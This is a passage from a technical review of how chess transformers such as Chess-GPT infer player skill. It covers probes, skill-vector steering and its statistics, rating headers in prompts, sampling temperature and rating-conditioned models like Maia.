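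Finally, researchers could compare the probe's output on two copies of a game that differ in a single move, with White playing a good move in one and a mistake in the other. A running estimate of skill should fall after the mistake by more than it rises after the good move, as Regan and Haworth's figures imply. The probe does respond to very bad play, since Karvonen found that it labels almost all games with 20 random opening moves as low-skill. But those games also look unlike anything in the training data, so a single ordinary mistake would be a cleaner test.

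### Evidence from other models

It's unclear whether anyone has repeated the rating probe on another chess model that has to infer skill from the moves. Two papers from 2026 examine skill inside chess transformers, but in both the researchers set the skill level themselves. *Playing Dumb* probes for chess concepts in Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as an input, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* compares a fixed network's internal computations at different rating settings. A rating probe on such a model might only recover the rating it was given.

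So far, the evidence that chess models infer a player's rating comes from two networks by one author, with the same architecture and the same training games. Replicating the result would take little effort, because the games and models are public, Karvonen's repository contains the probe code, and training a set of probes on the 8-layer model takes about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

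## Adding and subtracting the skill vector during play

A probe can't show whether Chess-GPT uses an estimate of skill when it chooses a move. To test this, Karvonen added αp, a positive or negative multiple of the skill vector p, to the residual stream during play and counted how often the model won.

### Two ways to find the direction

One version of the vector is the skill probe's high-rated weights minus its low-rated weights. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen expected this to work because the weights should point in roughly the direction that the model uses for skill. The probe can only give strong players a high score if its positive weights fall on activations that tend to be positive in their games, and its negative weights on activations that tend to be negative. Adding the high-rated weights and subtracting the low-rated weights each improved the model's play,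 but doing both worked best.

The contrastive vector is the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games, and calculating it doesn't require a probe. Karvonen calculated it separately for each layer from turns 25 to 35 of 2,000 games of each kind.

These two vectors usually point in different directions. If the activations in both groups of games are normally distributed around their averages μ with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has the direction

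$$p_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}), \qquad \text{while} \qquad p_{\text{contrastive}} = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, uncorrelated and with variances of 4 and 1, and both were 1 higher on average in strong players' games. The contrastive vector would be (1, 1), but the probe's weights would be proportional to (0.25, 1) because the first number is a noisier sign of skill. A noisy number may still have a large influence on the later layers, so the best direction for reading skill isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

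The contrastive vector also contains every other average difference between the two groups of games. If strong players tend to have more pieces left on turn 30, for example, adding the vector will also push the model towards its representation of a fuller board.

### Applying the vector

Each transformer layer ends with a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) whose last step adds 512 constants, the bias. Karvonen added αp to these constants:

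$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + W h + (b + \alpha p)$$

Here x_mid is the residual stream before the MLP, Wh is what the MLP computes from it, and b is the original bias. This is the same as adding αp to the residual stream after the layer, and it needs no extra computation during play.

The skill vector comes only from the middle of games, but the bias applies at every character, and Karvonen found that it worked at all stages of the game. The bias also changes how the model processes earlier moves, including its opponent's. The model uses those altered activations when it processes later characters, so the bias affects each new move both directly and through the earlier text.

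He then chose which layers to change and how strongly. The residual stream carries each addition to later layers, so additions at several layers accumulate, and the best scale was smaller when he changed more layers. He tried a range of settings, though not exhaustively, and reported the best. To raise the larger model's skill, he added the contrastive vector at layers 11 to 15 with a scale of 0.1. To lower it, he used layers 1 to 15 with a scale of −0.1. For the smaller model, the best settings were layers 4 to 7 with a scale of 0.1 to raise skill and layers 3 to 7 with a scale of −0.2 to lower it. His code numbers the layers from 0, so all four settings include the last layer.

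Even at a scale of 0.1, adding the skill vector may change the model's activations a lot. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* adds up the activations at every full stop from about turn 25 onwards, then divides by the number of games instead of the number of full stops. If each game supplies eight full stops, the vector is eight times as long as the average difference in activations between strong and weak players. A scale of 0.1 then adds 0.8 of that difference at each layer. Over five layers, this could come to about four times the difference if neighboring layers have similar vectors and the model doesn't cancel the additions. If the published results used vectors from this code, the additions may have taken the activations well outside their range in real games.

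To avoid adding or subtracting too much of the vector, Karvonen required more than 98% of moves to stay legal. Even at a 98% legal rate, a 40-move game has a 55% chance of containing at least one illegal attempt, compared with 8% at the larger model's normal rate of 99.8%. Karvonen doesn't explain how these attempts affect the score. If the model can lose a game because of them, some of the drop in win rate after subtracting the vector may come from illegal moves rather than weak ones.

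### The results

Karvonen had each model play 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish 16 at level 0, which could examine at most 100,000 positions per move. Half of the conditions began from the standard starting position and half from random boards, made by playing the first 20 moves at random. All results in this table use the contrastive vector.

| Model and starting position | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
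|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard board | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random board | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random board | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Differences in win rate are hard to compare across the scale, because going from 50% to 55% takes a smaller improvement than going from 90% to 95%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives

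$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{E}{1-E}$$

On the standard board, the larger model's 69.6% corresponds to a lead of 144 Elo points over Stockfish. Adding the vector increases the lead to 167 points, and subtracting it puts the model 348 points behind. The next table gives the change in Elo from the unmodified model in each case.

| Model and starting position | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
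| 16 layers, standard board | +23 | −490 |
| 8 layers, standard board | +36 | −490 |
| 16 layers, random board | +230 | −200 |
| 8 layers, random board | +155 | −280 |

These conversions again rest on a single opponent.

On the standard board, subtracting the vector has a far larger effect than adding it. Karvonen suggests that there is little room for improvement because the average rating in the training games, 1690, is higher than the model's own level. The two numbers come from different rating scales, but a similar argument doesn't depend on ratings. The vector is the same in every position, so it carries no information about which move is good. Adding it might lead the model to predict a stronger player's moves, but the model can only predict a strong move if it can find it. Predicting a weaker player's moves is easier because the model only has to raise the probability of moves that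 would otherwise be unlikely.

Karvonen looked for the settings that had the largest effect while keeping enough moves legal. A smaller scale would presumably have produced a smaller drop, so the 490-point drop doesn't correspond to any particular change in human skill.

### Whether the small gain is real

The larger model's gain on the standard board is only 2.7 percentage points, so it could be luck. With n games and an average score of p, the standard error of the average is at most

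$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and draws make it smaller. This gives 0.65 points for the unmodified model and 0.63 for the model with the vector. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.91 points. The gain is therefore about three standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.5 points, or from about 8 to 39 Elo. If the vector had no effect, a gain this large would occur in about one test in 700.

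That calculation is right for a single test, but Karvonen reported the best of several settings and doesn't say how many he tried. If he had tried 20 useless settings with 5,000 games each, the chance of at least one doing this well would be about 3%, rising to about 14% with 100 settings. However, he lists only one setting per model for adding the contrastive vector, and if he chose it for its results on random boards, the selection would hardly affect the standard-board figure.

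The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of data and measure the effect on another. *Playing Dumb*, for example, uses a training split to tune the strength of its changes to the chess model Maia-2. Here, playing another 5,000 games at the chosen setting would be enough.

The smaller model's gain of 5.2 points is more convincing. It is about five standard errors, which is too large to have occurred by chance under any plausible number of attempted settings. The vector probably improves play slightly in ordinary games.

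### Games that begin with random moves

Random openings reduce the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, a loss of about 420 Elo. Either the model can't play well from unusual positions or, as Karvonen argues, it is imitating the weak players who would open a game like this.

The evidence of weakness would build up quickly. If each random move doubled the odds that the player is weak, ten moves would raise even odds to about 1,000 to 1. The model's own moves may then keep its rating estimate low, because each one becomes part of the text. If the model imitates a weak player, its next few moves look like further evidence of weakness.

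To check this explanation, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The result is consistent with his explanation, but the probe can only classify games as "low" or "high", and it might classify such unfamiliar games as low for reasons unrelated to skill.

The increase in win rate after adding the vector is better evidence. Since the same vector is added in every game, it can't supply knowledge about where the pieces are or which moves are good. The model must already have been able to find the better moves but didn't play them without the vector.

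Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger chess network, can also find correct moves that it doesn't play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela would choose after each of its layers. In many chess puzzles, the middle layers favored the correct move, but the final output was a different one. The later layers tended to favor safer moves, and changing the activations to counter that preference recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela learned from games against itself, so imitation of weak players doesn't explain these errors.

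With the vector, the larger model regains 50% of the win rate it lost to the random opening, and the smaller model 46%. In Elo terms, they regain 55% and 54%. Either poor generalization explains part of the loss, or the vector is too crude to reverse all of it. Karvonen takes the larger model's greater improvement (2.6 times its win rate without the vector, compared with 2 times for the smaller model) as a sign that it may have more hidden ability. That seems right in absolute terms, but the vector recovers about the same share of the loss in both models.

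*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open what accounts for the other half. The model might struggle with positions unlike those in its training games, or a better intervention might recover more of its strength. Running the board probe on the random-opening games would help separate these explanations. If the probe located the pieces less accurately than in ordinary games, poor generalization would be part of the problem. If it was just as accurate, the model would still be representing the board correctly, and the problem would have to arise later, when the model evaluates or chooses moves.

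Subtracting the vector on random boards lowers the larger model's rating by another 200 Elo and the smaller one's by 280. This is unexpected if the random opening has already led the model to imitate very weak players, because there should be little skill left to remove. Perhaps random openings don't push the model's estimate of skill as low as it can go, and it can imitate even weaker players. Or subtracting the vector may also do general damage to the model.

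### Which vector works better

Karvonen writes that contrastive vectors did better than probe-derived ones in all of his skill tests, but the best results for the probe-derived vectors, in the paper's appendix, don't entirely support this.

| Test | Contrastive | Probe-derived |
|---|---|---|
| Added, random board, 16 layers | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Added, random board, 8 layers | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Subtracted, standard board, 16 layers | 11.9% | 7.9% |
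| Subtracted, standard board, 8 layers | 5.5% | 3.8% |

The contrastive vector is clearly better at raising skill in the smaller model. In the larger model, the one-point difference is about one standard error if both figures come from 5,000 games, so it could easily be chance. The probe-derived vector lowered the larger model's skill about 80 Elo further than the contrastive vector did, and the smaller model's about 70 Elo further. Chance can't explain these differences if these figures also come from 5,000 games each.

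The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Karvonen may have meant only the positive interventions, or counted a method as more successful if it kept more moves legal. The appendix doesn't give a legal-move rate for each setting, so readers can't check the second possibility from the published figures. The instructions in *chess_llm_interpretability* make the milder claim that contrastive vectors "tend to work a little better".

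Two different calculations produce vectors with similar effects, which is somewhat reassuring. But both calculations use the same kind of games and the same ratings, so a feature that merely correlates with skill could end up in both vectors.

### Would another vector do the same?

To show that the skill vector's effect is related to skill, we need to compare it with the effects of other vectors. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, but Karvonen's paper doesn't report one.

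Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer on Lichess games. In about 498,000 tests, they took the piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the model's internal board by subtracting the piece's vector, as Karvonen had done. The model's top prediction stayed the same in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% when they used a random vector of the same length.

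If Chess-GPT behaves similarly, a random vector would hardly affect its win rate, and the skill vector would easily pass the test. Passing wouldn't prove much, though, because nearly any meaningful direction should have a larger effect than a random one. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√512, or 0.04, along any given direction, so it barely changes anything the model uses.

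In the same experiments, Davis and colleagues also tested a vector that was far from random. They took the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game (about two or three moves by the players) and added them at the same length. The probability that the model gave to legal continuations fell from 99.7% to 55%, and was only 62% even when legality was judged by the later board. These activations came from the model's normal processing of a real game, yet adding them did considerable damage. A large drop in win rate after subtracting the skill vector could have a similar cause.

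A better control is a vector for a related concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests one for the absolute pin, where a piece can't legally move because that would expose its king to attack. The model is a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that evaluates moves without searching ahead. A linear probe detected pins well and did better than probes on an untrained model and on the raw board. Changing the activations along the pin direction also changed the model's predictions of the game's value. So far, this evidence is similar to the evidence for the skill vector.

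The next test used a placebo, the direction for a king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen standing on the same line, whether or not there is a pin. It was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but an equal change along it had a larger effect on the predictions. The pin direction's effect therefore wasn't good evidence that the model was using information about pins specifically.

A placebo for the skill vector could come from any other contrast between games. For example, one could subtract the average activation in slow games from the average in fast games by players with the same rating, or compare games with many captures to games with few. If subtracting one of these vectors, scaled to the same length, also lowered the model's rating by hundreds of Elo, the 490-point drop would be weak evidence that the vector represents skill. The result on random boards would be harder for a placebo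 to match, because the placebo would have to raise the win rate by 26 points, which general damage to the model is unlikely to do.

In the pin study's other control, changing the pin direction often altered the predicted value but rarely altered the model's recommended move. This is less of a worry here because Karvonen measured the results of whole games, which can only change if the moves do.

### How far a vector can be pushed

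Even a vector with the right direction only works within a certain range of strengths. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured this range for edits that remove a piece from the board. Their rule for changing the residual stream is

$$x' = x + \eta \, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} \, \lVert \text{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert$$

where u is the piece's vector and LayerNorm(x) is a rescaled version of the residual stream. The number η therefore gives the length of the push relative to the activations themselves. They varied it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and looked at the first 25 moves of 500 games.

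After the first move, a scale of about 0.3 made the edit succeed 92% of the time, with success measured by the probability that the model gave to moves that would be legal without the piece. The results were sensitive to values outside a narrow range. The center of this range at move x was approximately

$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

which is 0.56 at the first move, 0.40 at the second and 0.31 by the fourth. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that the center falls because each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the earlier ones did. They also suggest that the range narrows as the game goes on because the residual stream comes to hold finer distinctions, which a large push can overwrite.

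Karvonen kept α fixed for the whole game instead of adjusting it to the size of the activations at each character. The formula suggests that this matters mainly in the first few moves, after which the best scale is nearly constant. Keeping α fixed may matter less for changing skill than for editing the board, because removing a piece requires a precise change at one square, while making play generally stronger or weaker doesn't. But there is no published curve for skill to compare with the one for pieces. His results give only one positive and one negative scale for each model.

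For board edits, he did try changing the scale from move to move. When he searched for the best scale for each move, about 98% of the moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 92% at a fixed scale. The search used information about which moves were legal, so 98% is an upper limit and the search is not a practical method. The result suggests that most of the failures at a fixed scale came from a poor choice of scale rather than a wrong direction. A formula that sets the scale so that the probe's output reaches a chosen value did 1 to 2 points worse than a fixed scale.

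The same formula could make skill changes easier to interpret. Instead of choosing the α with the largest effect on the win rate, one could adjust α until the skill probe gave the score it normally gives to players rated 1500, and then measure how well the model played. The model's strength should fall gradually as the target rating falls. A sudden collapse would suggest that adding the vector was breaking something in the model.

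The choice of layer also matters. When Karvonen edited the smaller model's representation of the board at only one layer, the success rate was 7.7% at the first layer, rose to 85.5% at the fifth and fell to 42.5% at the last. His board probe was most accurate at the sixth layer. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* also found that the best layer for the probe wasn't the best layer for changing the model's output. An edit can fail because the model hasn't finished building the representation or has already used it.

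The skill vector should be tested separately at the last layer, because a vector added after that layer goes straight into the calculation of the next character. There it shifts the score of each of the 32 characters by an amount that barely changes from position to position. This might make castling or checks more likely, but it can't make them more likely only when they are good moves. All of Karvonen's best settings include the last layer along with earlier ones. Repeating the experiment without the last layer, and then with only the last layer, would show how much of the effect comes from a fixed preference for certain characters.

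### Whether weakened play looks like weak human play

Karvonen reports only win rates, so it isn't clear whether the weakened model makes the kinds of mistakes that weaker human players make. A person rated 1200 often plays sensible opening moves and then overlooks a simple threat. The weakened model might instead choose moves that no player at any level would consider.

Other work on chess models has gone a little further in testing what lies between two kinds of player. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), each player has a vector that represents their style. For 100 pairs of a weaker and a stronger player, the researchers moved gradually from one vector to the other:

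$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{strong}}$$

As λ went from 0 to 1, the resulting player's skill rose from the weaker player's level to the stronger player's. Adding vectors for particular habits, such as making good use of a pair of bishops, to the styles of 2,000 players changed those habits as intended, with only modest effects on others. These are vectors for individual players in a system designed to imitate them, so the results don't carry over to Chess-GPT. But it would be useful to measure in Chess-GPT, too, whether intermediate pushes produce intermediate skill and which other features of the model's play change along the way.

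A more direct test is to check how well the altered model predicts the moves in real games. This test should work best early in the game, because by turn 30 the model has probably already picked up most of the evidence that a player is weak. If subtracting the vector lowers the model's estimate of skill, subtracting the right amount should improve its predictions for weak players and worsen them for strong ones. If subtracting it only damages the model, the predictions should get worse for everyone.

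## Changing the prompt or the sampling instead of the activations

Adding a skill vector requires access to a model's activations. Someone without that access can still change how well the model plays by describing the players in the prompt or by changing how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities.

### What a header tells a language model

Chess-GPT can't read a PGN header, but a general language model that has read chess records on the internet has probably seen many. Here is an invented header for a game between two weak players:

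```
[White "Miller, Anna"]
[Black "Novak, Jan"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "1050"]
[BlackElo "1080"]

1.
```

And here is the same header for two strong ones:

```
[White "Miller, Anna"]
[Black "Novak, Jan"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2450"]
[BlackElo "2480"]

1.
```

A stated rating changes the starting point of the running total of log-odds from the first section. If 99 out of 100 players with "2450" beside their name are of the strong type, the total starts at 4.6 instead of 0, a difference equal to between six and seven of the informative moves in that example. Later moves can still outweigh the stated rating. After ten moves that each double the odds of a weak player, the odds are about 10:1 that the player is weak.

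Names work the same way if the model was trained on text about the players. The result tag is different because it describes an outcome that comes after the moves. "1-0" means that White won, so a model that uses the tag should predict good moves from White, mistakes from Black, or both.

A model may also learn to ignore the rating tags. Knowing a player's type makes each move only slightly easier to predict, and this advantage shrinks as the moves reveal the type. Using the tags therefore lowers the training loss only slightly, and mostly early in a game.

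### Changing only what the header states

The most direct test is in *ChessGPT* (2023), by Feng, Luo and colleagues. Their model, ChessGPT-Base, is a different kind of network from Karvonen's, despite the similar name. It is a general language model with 2.8 billion parameters that they trained further on chess games, books, forums and annotated games. Many of the games had headers with both players' ratings.

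Each prompt included a rating from one of four ranges, and the model gave White's next move. The move's score was based on how often it won in the underlying games. Random moves scored about 50.

| Stated rating | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 ± 0.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 ± 1.0 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 ± 1.0 |

Raising the stated rating by 2,000 points raised the score by 0.4, well within the margin of error, and the results for Black were similar. Feng and colleagues suspect that the model learned one average way of playing for all ratings. The scores of real players in each range would be needed to judge how surprising this result is. If people rated 800 and 2800 differed by only a point or two on this measure, the test couldn't have detected an effect even in a model that imitated them perfectly.

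Most other evidence concerns gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It continues a text instead of replying in a chat, and people soon noticed that it played chess far better than OpenAI's chat models. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected it to Lichess and prompted it with a header that named Garry Kasparov (rated 2900) and Magnus Carlsen (rated 2800) as the players and gave the result as a draw. He writes that the ratings don't matter much, but he didn't run a comparison.

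Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, tested whether changing the prompt's header affects the model's rating. He played the model against Stockfish 16 at several levels, using a header for a world championship match between Carlsen (2885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812). In 99 games he replaced it with a header for an ordinary tournament, with player names combined from those of real grandmasters and ratings of 2737 and 2612. With illegal moves counted as losses, the model's rating was 1742 with the original header and 1752 with the altered one.

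Acher concludes that there is no magic header, and the results are consistent with that, but they are imprecise. With about 240 games for the original header and 99 for the altered one, the standard error of the difference is around 44 Elo, so the altered header could have lowered the model's rating by 75 points or raised it by 95. Both headers also describe players about a thousand points above the model's own level, so the model had nothing to gain from estimating their skill more precisely. A header with ratings of 1000 would have been a much more informative test, since a model can play worse than its best.

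The result tag may have visibly affected Acher's games. Both of his headers give the result as "1-0". Of the 439 games against Stockfish, 70 ended when the model wrote something other than a legal move, and in 49 of those it wrote "1-0" instead of a move. The model was playing Black in 48 of those 49 games. Acher reads this as something between a resignation and an accident of text completion, and notes that White was clearly winning in 44 of the 48.

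The explanation may be simpler: the header already gave the result as a win for White, so once White was winning, "1-0" was a likely way for the record to end. If so, changing the tag to "0-1" should make these endings occur instead in games where the model plays White and is losing.

The tag didn't obviously make the model play badly as Black, though. Its rating over all games was 1671 with Black and 1715 with White, but moving first gives White some advantage anyway. When Acher left out the games with illegal moves, its rating was higher with Black (1809) than with White (1725).

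### When the moves contradict the header

Carlini gave the model a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, with a header that still named Kasparov and Carlsen. The model replied with the same terrible move. Naming champions in the header doesn't always make good moves more likely, because the model's reply depends on how people continue from such a position. Carlini points out that Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once played these same moves in a real game.

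In a larger experiment, Carlini matched several thousand Lichess puzzles, which are taken from real games, to the full records of those games. He then used a program to construct other legal games that reached the same positions through absurd moves, such as giving away a queen for nothing. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the absurd histories as after the real ones.

Since the board was identical, the move history must have caused the drop. Carlini suggests that the model may be imitating weak players, or that the unusual sequence may have damaged its representation of the board. These are the same two explanations given for Chess-GPT's losses after random openings. Unlike with Chess-GPT, nobody could add a skill vector to see how much strength would return, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's weights.

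Acher's games are weak evidence against the second explanation. He let the model take over after ten random moves, and it made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games, so it seems to have kept track of the pieces well enough to play legally. He didn't estimate its strength in these games because the random moves often left one side with a large advantage.

The model's training data also matters. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), the chess games in GPT-4's training data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI selected games for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the same way, its training data contained few complete games by weak players. The model would then have had little from which to learn how players rated 1000 play, and absurd moves would resemble unfamiliar text more than a beginner's game.

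The model can still predict ordinary players' moves under a champion's header. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested it on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, with players spread about evenly over the rating scale. Every prompt used Carlini's header, regardless of who had played the game. The model's top choice matched the human's move 53.7% of the time. The comparison was a set of networks trained on human games at separate rating levels. Using the network closest in rating for each game, the set matched 51.6% of moves.

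So the false header did little harm. The model may not have used it, the moves may have outweighed it, or it may have lowered the score by a few points compared with a true header. Running the same positions with the players' real ratings would separate the last possibility from the other two. This would also be a more sensitive test than playing full games, since each position gives a result and the study had nearly a million of them.

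### Role prompts and familiar notation

The instruction "You are a chess grandmaster" may affect a model differently from a high rating in a game header, though both suggest strong play. The header is part of a record that the model continues, whereas the instruction addresses a chat model, which its developers have trained further to do as users ask. The model might follow the instruction by looking for a better move, without estimating anyone's rating.

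The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of such an instruction, because its prompt combines the instruction to play as a grandmaster who must win as quickly as possible with the full list of moves, supplied before every reply. With this prompt, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT played legally for 20 to 30 moves and beat the weakest level of Stockfish on Lichess. In ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another. The difference was much smaller with GPT-4.

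The effect is large, but it comes from only four games with the prompt and two without. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* attributes it mainly to the list of moves, which makes the prompt resemble the chess records in the training data. Acher also told the chat models that they were top grandmasters, and GPT-4 still reached only about 1300. He hardly varied the wording, so his games don't show whether the role made any difference.

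Familiar notation can help a lot even when the prompt doesn't mention the players' skill. Willison summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which three examples, each pairing a list of moves with a valid reply, gave chat models what he calls a huge boost. Asking a model to repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own also helped. Acher found that a plain header worked better with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct than a sentence explaining that this was a chess game.

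Comparing a grandmaster's header with no header is a poor test of whether a model uses ratings, because any header makes the text look more like a chess record. The comparison has to be between two prompts that differ only in the numbers, like the invented pair above, or between "you are a grandmaster" and "you are a beginner" with the same list of moves.

All these models are now old, and their successors, mostly chat models that reason at length before they answer, still aren't good at chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached 758 Elo. Epoch AI (2025) tested leading models on puzzles that give the position directly instead of a list of moves, and the best score as of December 2025 was below 40%. The best general models of mid-2026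 play about as well as a casual player and still lose some games through illegal moves.

Those figures come from different opponents and rating scales, so the gap between 758 and Acher's 1750 is only approximate. *LLM Chess* also found that results varied widely with the prompt and the format of the conversation. A study of rating prompts on current models would have to keep the format fixed, or it could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the rating prompt.

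### Sampling temperature

The other outside control leaves the prompt as it is and changes how a program chooses among the model's possible continuations. The temperature τ determines how strongly that choice favors the likeliest options:

$$p_\tau(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the program follows the model's own probabilities. As τ approaches 0, it nearly always picks the likeliest option.

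If five players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and each make a different mistake the other 40%, a model that has learned from all five gives the best move a probability of 60% and each mistake 8%. At temperature τ = 1, it plays as well as any one of them. At τ = 0.5, it finds the best move 92% of the time, and near τ = 0 it almost always does. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote here because the players all favor the same good move but make different mistakes.

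In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this and tested it experimentally. They say a model "transcends" when it outperforms every player it learned from. They prove that this can't happen at τ = 1 if each player is equally likely to have produced the move in any given position, because the model's average result is then the average of the players' results. It happens at low enough temperatures if always choosing the most likely move gets better results than the best player.

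The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023, using the same kind of character-by-character text as Karvonen. Each model's training data included only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and gave the moves and the result but no ratings. The researchers then played each model against three levels of Stockfish, 100 games per level, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

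At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The researchers calibrated these ratings to Lichess's scale by first playing Stockfish against Lichess bots with known ratings. The model capped at 1000 played close to 500 points above the best players in its training data, far more than calibration errors could explain.

The improvement comes from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the moves it made at temperature 0.001 with those it would have made at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious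 blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

The model capped at 1500 did not outperform its players. Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, so it can't remove a mistake that most players make. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model at τ = 1 avoids it 40% of the time, while a model near τ = 0 always falls for it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' moves were indeed less varied in the data with higher caps.

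Their measure of variety covers mainly openings and some endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. Both successful models stopped at about 1500, which could also be because a network of this size cannot play much better, whatever its data. A larger network trained on the same games could settle which explanation is right. If it also failed to rise above 1500, the lack of variety would be the more likely cause.

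Temperature affects other models as well. In Acher's games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating fell from 1742 at temperature 0 to 1519 at 0.8. The drop was almost as large (1789 to 1573) when he counted only legal games, so the rise in the share of games with an illegal move, from 12% to 29%, isn't the main reason. The model in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* takes ratings as an input. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always chose the most likely move. Its rating input was at or near 2500 in both cases, so most of the 124-point difference should be due to the sampling.

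These gains are larger than the 23 to 36 Elo that Karvonen got from adding the skill vector in ordinary games, although the models and opponents differ. They also have a different source, because lowering the temperature doesn't change the model's forecast for the next move or any estimate of skill behind it. If the model confidently estimates that the player is a beginner, it will still choose a beginner's most likely move, but without the rarer blunders.

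Over a whole game, sampling at low temperature can also change the model's skill estimate. The chosen moves become part of the text, and if they look stronger than a typical player's, a model that estimates skill should raise its estimate and predict better moves later in the game. Part of the gain from low temperature could come from this feedback. One could measure it by running a skill probe on games that a model played at temperatures of 0.001 and 1.

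When a model writes moves one character at a time, even a temperature near 0 doesn't guarantee the most likely move. Suppose it gives one queen move a probability of 35% and two knight moves 20% each, with the rest spread over other pieces. N then has a 40% chance of being the first letter and Q only 35%, so the model writes N and plays a knight move, even though the queen move was more likely than either knight move.

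### What the output can't reveal

Suppose a model plays 300 rating points worse when its header states a rating of 1000 instead of 2500. The header might have lowered the same internal skill estimate that the model forms from the moves. But the model could also have learned separate associations, such as certain openings following low ratings in a header, without combining them with what it infers from play.

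Giving the model a header that conflicts with the moves wouldn't show whether the two feed one running total or act through separate mechanisms. If they feed one total, the header should matter less as the game goes on. But the same would happen with separate mechanisms if the one that processes the moves became more influential with every turn. Any difference between the two accounts would also be hard to detect in win rates.

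Testing whether the header acts through the shared estimate requires a model with open weights that accepts headers, such as ChessGPT-Base, and a probe trained on games without headers. If the header does act this way, changing only the stated rating should shift the probe's output on the same moves, and subtracting the resulting skill vector should make a game with a strong header continue like one with a weak header. The stated rating had no measurable effect on ChessGPT-Base's moves, so there may be nothing to explain in that model. A probe could still show whether the rating changes the model's skill estimate without affecting its moves, or doesn't change the estimate either.

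## Models trained with the rating as an input

Researchers who want a program to play like a person of a given strength can build the rating into the model instead of relying on a header. They either train a separate network for each range of ratings or convert the players' ratings into numbers that the model uses in every prediction. These models don't have to infer a rating from the moves, so they show how much a correct rating helps reproduce a player's moves and strength.

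### One network per rating range

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in the same hundred-point rating range, from 1100–1199 for the lowest network to 1900–1999 for the highest. Maia has no rating input, so a user sets the rating by picking a network.

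The networks have the same general design as Leela Chess Zero. They take the board as a grid, along with the previous twelve half-moves, and output a probability for each move. Leela searches through continuations before it moves, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the search because it made their predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

Their measure, move-matching accuracy, is the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the person played. It excludes each player's first five moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Each network was most accurate on players in or near its own rating range. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% on players in the 1200 range, and the 1900 network peaked at 52.9% on players in the 1900 range.

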